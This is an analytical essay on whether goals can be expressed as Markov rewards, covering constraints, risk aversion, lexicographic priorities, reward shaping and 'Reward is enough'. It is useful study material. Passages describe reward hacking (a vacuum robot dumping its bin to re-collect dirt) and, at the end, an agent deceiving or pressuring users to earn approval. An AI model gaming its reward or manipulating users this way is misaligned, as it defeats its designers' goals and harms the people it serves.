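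These violations affect policies. In an example from Szepesvári (2020), *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent starts in a left-hand or a right-hand state. On the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move right for an $r_1$ of 1 and an $r_2$ of −1. On the right, it can only stay, which earns 1 on both scores. Suppose only the first step counts, the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4, and expected $r_2$ must be at least 0. The best policy moves from left to right with probability 1/3, which gives an expected $r_2$ of 0 and an expected $r_1$ of 1/2. Never moving gives an expected $r_1$ of only 1/4, and always moving violates the limit on $r_2$. An ordinary reward can't make this random policy the unique best one, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well.

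Merging the scores into $r_1+\lambda r_2$ doesn't help either. Moving then earns $1-\lambda$, so the agent always moves if $\lambda$ is below 1 and never moves if it is above 1. At 1, all policies tie. Szepesvári instead proposes improving the policy slowly, with a gradient method designed for a single reward, while adjusting $\lambda$ faster. If the policy changes faster than $\lambda$, it keeps switching between always moving and never moving. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints, but that single-reward methods still deserve priority because solutions to harder problems can build on them.

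Bowling and colleagues respond by questioning the goals. They propose an axiom called sequential consistency, which follows from independence. It requires the preference between two continuations of a history to be the same whether that history was certain or only one of several possibilities. Suppose a coin toss leads to $Z$ on heads and to a choice between $X$ and $Y$ on tails. Before the toss, the best plan is to choose $X$ on tails, because the average is then $(5,0)$. After the coin lands on tails, $X$ violates the limit and the agent should switch to $Y$, even though the plan already covered this case.

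That objection is strong if the agent chooses only once. It is weaker when the limit applies to many runs together, as with a robot that has to maintain a certain success rate, one of Szepesvári's examples. A taxi company with a thousand cars may be able to offset the risks of some trips with the safety of others, and it has no reason to change its plan whenever one coin lands on tails.

A limit that applies to every run is much easier to express. The utility of a run could be its total $r_1$ if its total $r_2$ is at least 0, and a large negative number otherwise. This utility satisfies the vNM axioms, and including a running total of $r_2$ in the state provides the memory it needs.

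### Avoiding risk

Someone who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 0 or 11 is risk-averse, because the gamble has a higher average. Risk aversion can be formalised by scoring a policy as its average total reward minus a weight $c$ times the variance of the total. In the 2023 paper's example, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the chances are even, always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the score is $1.5-c/4$. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so the score is 1. When $c$ is above 2, the second policy is best, and it requires the agent to remember the first reward.

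Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and say that augmenting the state overcomes it. This is only partly right. If the state records the first reward, a programmer can reward the opposite choice and so obtain the best policy. But the variance penalty also breaks independence, and adding memory cannot fix that. A certain 2 scores 2 and a certain 0 scores 0. Mixing each evenly with another 0 turns the certain 2 into a coin flip between 2 and 0, which scores $1-c$, and leaves the certain 0 at 0. The order therefore reverses when $c$ is above 1. With larger totals, it reverses at smaller values of $c$.

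The coin flip now ranks below both of the outcomes it mixes, but its expected total reward always lies between theirs. No reward, even one that depends on the entire history, can therefore reproduce the whole ranking. Limiting the independence axiom to chance in the environment, as Pitis does, wouldn't change this, because the environment can flip the coin.

Other forms of risk aversion fit the axioms. Let $G$ be the undiscounted total of rewards that are never negative, and let the goal be to maximise the average of

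$$u=1-e^{-\beta G}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. Putting a transition $t$ with reward $r(t)$ in front of a history $h$ gives

$$u(t\cdot h)=\big(1-e^{-\beta r(t)}\big)+e^{-\beta r(t)}\,u(h)$$

This has the form that the Markov Reward Theorem requires, with a new reward of $1-e^{-\beta r(t)}$ and a discount of $\gamma(t)=e^{-\beta r(t)}$. If $\beta=\ln 2$, each original reward of 1 becomes a reward of 1/2 and halves the value of everything after it. A certain total of 1 is then worth 1/2, while an even chance of 0 or 3 is worth only 7/16. The discount here reflects that the agent values further reward less the more it has already earned, rather than impatience. A negative original reward would need a discount above 1, which the fifth axiom excludes.

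Skalse and Abate reach the opposite conclusion about exponential utility because they keep the discount fixed, at 0.5 or more, and apply the utility to a discounted total. In their setting, if two rewards rank all trajectories the same way, one reward's discounted total is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, so no second reward can reproduce the exponential curve. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where the agent can reach each state by only one route, so the state already contains the history, as it would after augmentation.

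Keeping a running total in the state also allows other goals that depend on the final sum. Abel and Ho cite Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), who use such a total, called a stock, for goals like keeping the return within a given range.

### Absolute priorities

The vacuum cleaner's owner may accept a 5% chance of a broken vase in return for a clean flat, but no chance of injuring the cat. This breaks continuity, since no gamble that risks injuring the cat can be as good as a dirty floor. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if a goal satisfies the other three vNM axioms but not continuity, its utilities are lists of numbers. These lists are compared like words in a dictionary, so a later entry matters only when all earlier entries tie.

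Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events, with a list of rewards for each event and a matrix in place of the discount. Their Safety First axiom, which describes the owner's attitude to the cat, posits an outcome so bad that a gamble with any chance of it is worse than every safe gamble. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, each event needs only two rewards. The agent first minimises the probability of disaster, then maximises reward among equally safe policies.

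Lexicographic goals are better behaved than limits on averages because they satisfy the independence axiom. If the multipliers that correspond to ordinary discounts are below 1, a finite problem always has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is best from every starting state.

A large penalty comes close to an absolute priority, but it always allows trade-offs. If the penalty for injuring the cat is 1,000,000 points, a robot will accept a risk just under 1 in 100,000 for 10 extra points of cleaning. In a known flat with only a few policies to choose from, a big enough penalty makes the right policy score highest, but no finite penalty works in every environment.

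Still, few people would want a robot that followed the axiom strictly. Two real policies rarely have exactly the same probability of disaster, so the second entry would hardly ever matter, and if the robot were safest in its dock, it would never clean. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. Wray and colleagues had already proposed an algorithm in 2015 that allows some slack in each objective before moving on to the next.

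### Values that cannot be ranked

Completeness fails if a goal involves values that nobody can compare. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy. If a just verdict and a merciful one were equally good, then slightly improving the merciful one would make it better than the just one. Often it doesn't, and in those cases the two verdicts can't have been equally good.

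A scalar reward gives every option a number, so it can't match a ranking that leaves some pairs of options uncompared. But Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that without completeness, and with a suitable form of continuity, a utility function can still agree with every comparison a person does make. It also adds comparisons that the person would not have made. An agent that maximises it will never choose an option when the person prefers another available one.

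Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that living things routinely violate completeness. Grass and grasshoppers evolved to fill different niches, they argue, and there is no fact about which is better. They also describe an organism's ultimate goal, surviving long enough to reproduce, as a threshold to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. But the axiom concerns how a single goal ranks histories, so it doesn't require a comparison between grasshoppers and grass. A pass-or-fail threshold is also complete, since it ranks every success above every failure and treats all successes as equal. An agent with that goal would maximise its probability of success.

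Hamidi and Deacon have a better case against independence. Animals have many drives, but one function can combine them. Body temperature and blood acidity also have lethal limits, so they compare an animal to an agent with constraints, which might gather food while keeping its risk of death within a budget. Such a budget breaks independence, as the taxi's limit did. The lethal limits themselves don't, because death is an event in a particular life, not an average over many lives, and a transition with a discount of 0 represents it well. Hamidi and Deacon say they aren't contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

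### Human irrationality

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many ways people depart from the vNM model. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from pursuing it well. For example, a chess player who blunders still wants to win. The same applies to errors about probability, such as judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler one it includes.

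The reply works less well when what people want is itself inconsistent. Someone may prefer \$110 in 101 days to \$100 in 100 days, but after the 100 days have passed, take \$100 at once over \$110 the next day. The axioms can't settle whether taking the immediate \$100 is a lapse or expresses what the person wants. If it is a lapse, the person's real goal may satisfy all five axioms. If both choices express what the person wants, adding 100 uneventful days before the two payments reverses the preference between them, which violates the fifth axiom.

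## What the result means for writing rewards and for "reward is enough"

The Markov Reward Theorem gives the conditions under which a suitable reward exists. A designer still has to find that reward, and the agent still has to learn from it.

### What the designer sees and sends

An objective goal is defined over the designer's observations instead of the agent's, which can make the goal much easier to reward. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants it to empty its bin when the bin is full and not before. The bin is transparent, so the owner can see how full it is, but the robot has no sensor for this. The owner gives a reward of 1 if the robot empties a full bin, −1 if it empties a bin that isn't full, and 0 otherwise. This reward is Markov for the owner because the owner's latest observation shows both how full the bin was and whether the robot emptied it.

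The reward isn't Markov for the robot, because emptying the bin while facing a bare floor earns −1 after two patches of dirt and 1 after three. When the bin is empty, moving on is better than emptying it, but adding three pick-ups before both options reverses that preference, which breaks the fifth axiom. A robot that remembers its history can still earn every available point by counting pick-ups, but one that acts only on its latest image can't reliably tell when to empty the bin. The owner could fix this by adding a light to the bin, visible to the camera, that shows when to empty it.

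Bowling and colleagues have the designer discount the rewards before sending them, so to a learning program that isn't given the step number, the same action appears to become almost worthless over a long run. If the owner's discount is 0.9 and the program applies its own discount of 0.9, as many standard ones would, the effective discount is 0.81 and the robot pursues a more short-sighted goal than its owner's. In practice, it seems better to send rewards and discounts separately.

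### Where a reward can go wrong

The theorem helps a designer recognise goals that no Markov reward can express, such as keeping average safety above a limit. Even when a goal satisfies all five axioms, the designer may still choose the wrong reward, or training may produce an agent that pursues something other than its reward.

Choosing the wrong reward can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly without doing what the designer wanted. If the vacuum cleaner gets 1 for every patch of dirt it picks up, it can tip its bin onto the floor and collect the same three patches over and over. A Markov reward can express the owner's real goal, a clean floor, by giving 1 for each patch picked up and −1 for each patch dropped. Tipping out the bin and cleaning up then earns nothing overall. Both rewards satisfy the axioms, but the first expresses the goal of maximising pick-ups, which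 isn't what the owner wants.

The questions in Bowling and colleagues' algorithm would expose this mistake, because the owner would have to compare dropping dirt with doing nothing. But a robot with a camera has far too many transitions for anyone to judge, so designers attach rewards to the few events they think of.

They also add rewards for progress, a practice called shaping, and this can go wrong in the same way. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who wants to beat the previous day's time. If faster days earn a reward and slower days cost nothing, the best plan is to keep slowing down and speeding up again. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over $n$ steps, the discounted additions sum to

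$$\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

With a constant discount below 1 and a finite number of states, the first term shrinks to 0. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount in the long run, so the best policies stay the best.

The other failure arises in training. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not, in general, aim at reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising trash and carrying it. The robot may later work out that the button produces reward, but it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has strengthened its tendency to deal with trash rather than any tendency to seek reward.

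Turner acknowledges that some learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, carries the value of each state back to the states that lead to it, so a large reward on the other side of the world eventually affects what the agent does now. But these guarantees depend on conditions that real agents don't meet, such as trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy an agent in the real world. Turner also notes that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness.

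Turner's essay reports no experiments and covers only model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without learning a model of the environment. It makes a good case that selecting agents for high reward doesn't guarantee that they will seek reward, but gives less reason to think that they never will.

Turner also claims that reward is best understood as a way of reinforcing behaviour, not as a kind of utility. The theorem shows that a designer can use Markov rewards to state a utility exactly. But those rewards also have to train the agent, and the most accurate statement of a goal may be a poor training signal. For example, a reward given only when the whole flat is clean may express the owner's goal perfectly but give a new robot nothing to learn from for weeks.

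### What a reward commits its designer to

In "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning", Abel and colleagues conclude from the theorem that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and so should ask whether that is appropriate. For example, a household robot with such a reward will treat a walk on the beach and breakfast as comparable, even if its owner has no view on how they compare. Abel and colleagues quote Chang's remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as mass or length.

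This lesson doesn't depend on the disputed "only if" in Bowling and colleagues' conclusion, because a ranking of histories by expected discounted reward always satisfies the axioms.

Abel and colleagues go too far when they write that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals. They cite the Allais paradox. Many people prefer \$1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of \$1 million removed from both options, so independence requires the same preference in both. Independence excludes this pattern, but exponential utility is risk-averse and satisfies all five axioms.

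### Other ways to state a goal

Abel and colleagues recommend being open to other languages for expressing goals. Abel and Ho develop this idea with a comparison from linguistics, in which rewards are the syntax of a goal and the preferences they express are its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, since doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. Two notations can also have the same meaning but differ in how easy they are to compute with. Markov rewards, for example, suit dynamic programming, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. A designer has to weigh both the goals a notation can express and the computation it requires. The comparison separates these two considerations but doesn't provide a new algorithm.

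*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 notations. It counts one as at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment. The paper settles all 289 ordered pairs, but considers only policies that depend only on the current state.

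One of the 17 is linear temporal logic, in which a designer could write "eventually dock, but not until the floor is clean" and rank policies by the probability that the statement comes true. This covers many goals that involve the past. But in an environment without chance, each deterministic policy makes the statement either true or false, so the statement can't put three such policies in strict order, which ordinary rewards can do. A reward machine, another option, uses a finite set of states to track what has happened and changes the reward accordingly. It can express everything a Markov reward can, as well as goals that need a finite memory.

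Neither Markov rewards nor reward machines can express every goal based on average reward if the discount is fixed below 1. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step until it falls down the stairs, and 0 forever after. With a discount of 0.99, a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step lowers its discounted total only from 100 to 99.99. But its long-run average drops from 1 to 0, because it is certain to fall eventually. Bowling and colleagues avoid much of this problem by allowing a discount of 1.

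More expressive notations can require many more reward functions. One of them gives the agent several rewards and ranks policies by any function of the expected totals. Its full expressive power requires a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or 40,000 functions for 100 states and four actions. Subramani and colleagues found no notation that was both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques, though they compared only expressiveness in detail and left computational requirements to later work.

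Other researchers work directly from preferences instead of rewards. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) found that completeness and transitivity don't guarantee a best policy, even in tasks with a fixed number of steps. In their counterexample, an agent should plan before a random event to avoid a certain action, but should take that action if one of the possible outcomes occurs, so no policy is best both before and after the event.

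Half of the independence axiom is enough to prevent this. It requires that if A is at least as good as B, mixing each with the same C leaves A's mixture at least as good as B's, though a strict preference may become a tie. A deterministic best policy then exists, and an agent can find it by working backwards from the last step. Continuity isn't needed, so this covers lexicographic goals. Abel and Ho list these goals as unsuited to dynamic programming, which seems too pessimistic for tasks of this kind.

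However, the procedure may have to consider every possible history. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that a summary of the history is enough if it contains what the agent needs to predict the next observation and to update the summary itself, and if the goal depends only on how often each combination of summary and action occurs.

A later paper gives up transitivity as well. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, replace the reward for each state and action with a number for each pair of them, which measures how strongly the user prefers one to the other. Such preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose a user judges three ways of walking by position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three:

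| | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Walk B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Walk C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

If a user prefers a robot's walk A to walk B, B to C, and C to A, no scalar reward fits those preferences. Majority votes can produce the same pattern even when every voter is consistent, which matters for systems trained on many people's ratings. The 2026 paper looks for a policy that at least breaks even, on average, against every other policy. In the robot example, if the user cares equally about each of the three comparisons, the robot should spend a third of its time on each walk.

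Finding such a policy takes little computation. With 10 states and four actions, a standard method would treat each of about a million deterministic policies as a separate option. Colaço Carr and colleagues reduce the problem to a linear program with 51 variables and 91 constraints, and prove that its size grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. Their proof assumes that every fixed policy eventually settles into a single set of states, which excludes a flat with two separate places where the robot could get stuck for good. The preferences also compare single moments, so a preference for docking only after cleaning would still require the state to record whether the robot has cleaned.

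They tested a version of their method for large problems on 13 simulated-robot tasks, most of which lasted up to 2,048 steps. Only two of the tasks had circular preferences. On 12 of the 13, the confidence interval for the method's learning efficiency was above or overlapped with the interval for an earlier preference-based method. They conclude that their method is significantly more efficient, but overlapping intervals may mean there was no difference, so the evidence is weaker than 12 out of 13 suggests.

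### "Reward is enough"

The reward hypothesis is easy to confuse with a bolder claim about intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities, such as perception, language and social skills, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals who might steal them.

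"Reward is enough" argues that the choice of reward may matter little if the environment is rich enough. An agent that gets 1 for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and eventually set up a company. The paper's evidence from existing systems is narrower. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It still mastered openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

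A designer can obviously produce a particular ability by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving a point for every correct sentence. Silver and colleagues claim that abilities will appear without such rewards, because the agent needs those abilities for something else. They also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error will acquire these abilities in practice. They do not guarantee how much experience this takes, and they acknowledge that learning fails in some artificial environments.

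The reward hypothesis, by contrast, is about whether a given goal can be expressed as a reward. Silver and colleagues distinguish it from "reward is enough" in a footnote, and neither claim implies the other. Every goal could have a matching reward even if no agent ever became intelligent by maximising one. And the pebble collector might develop every human ability even though no scalar reward can express an absolute priority on the cat's safety.

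Turner's argument leaves "Reward is enough" largely intact, because a robot that cares about trash rather than reward still needs perception and planning to collect a lot of trash. The argument matters more for predicting what a capable agent would do with its abilities.

Vamplew and colleagues replied to Silver and colleagues in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue that general AI needs several rewards, both to develop it and to align it, meaning to make its goals match what people want. The theorem partly supports the claim about alignment, since it shows that a single Markov reward would distort some human goals, including absolute priorities and values that people can't compare. It gives much less support to the claim about development, because an agent could acquire an ability while pursuing a goal that fits the axioms.

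Silver and colleagues can also use the theorem, because having several objectives doesn't in itself rule out a scalar reward if people accept trade-offs between them that satisfy the axioms. But their statement that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities and different trade-offs over time needs qualifying, because a penalty on variance violates the independence axiom and adding up objectives with different discounts requires extra memory. Even a list of rewards, each with its own minimum, cannot express some sets of acceptable policies, according to a proof by Miura that Subramani and colleagues cite.

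In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton returned to the question of where rewards should come from. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. If a user asks for help getting fit, a neural network might compute a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's feedback would adjust that network. Because people can correct the reward as they go, this approach could help when the first choice of reward is wrong.

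But a capable agent can also influence the feedback. It might earn approval by deceiving or pressuring the user, and if that works, further training will strengthen the habit. The result is much the same whether the agent is deliberately seeking reward or has simply learned to deceive. None of this violates an axiom, since a Markov reward can express the goal "maximise the user's reported satisfaction".
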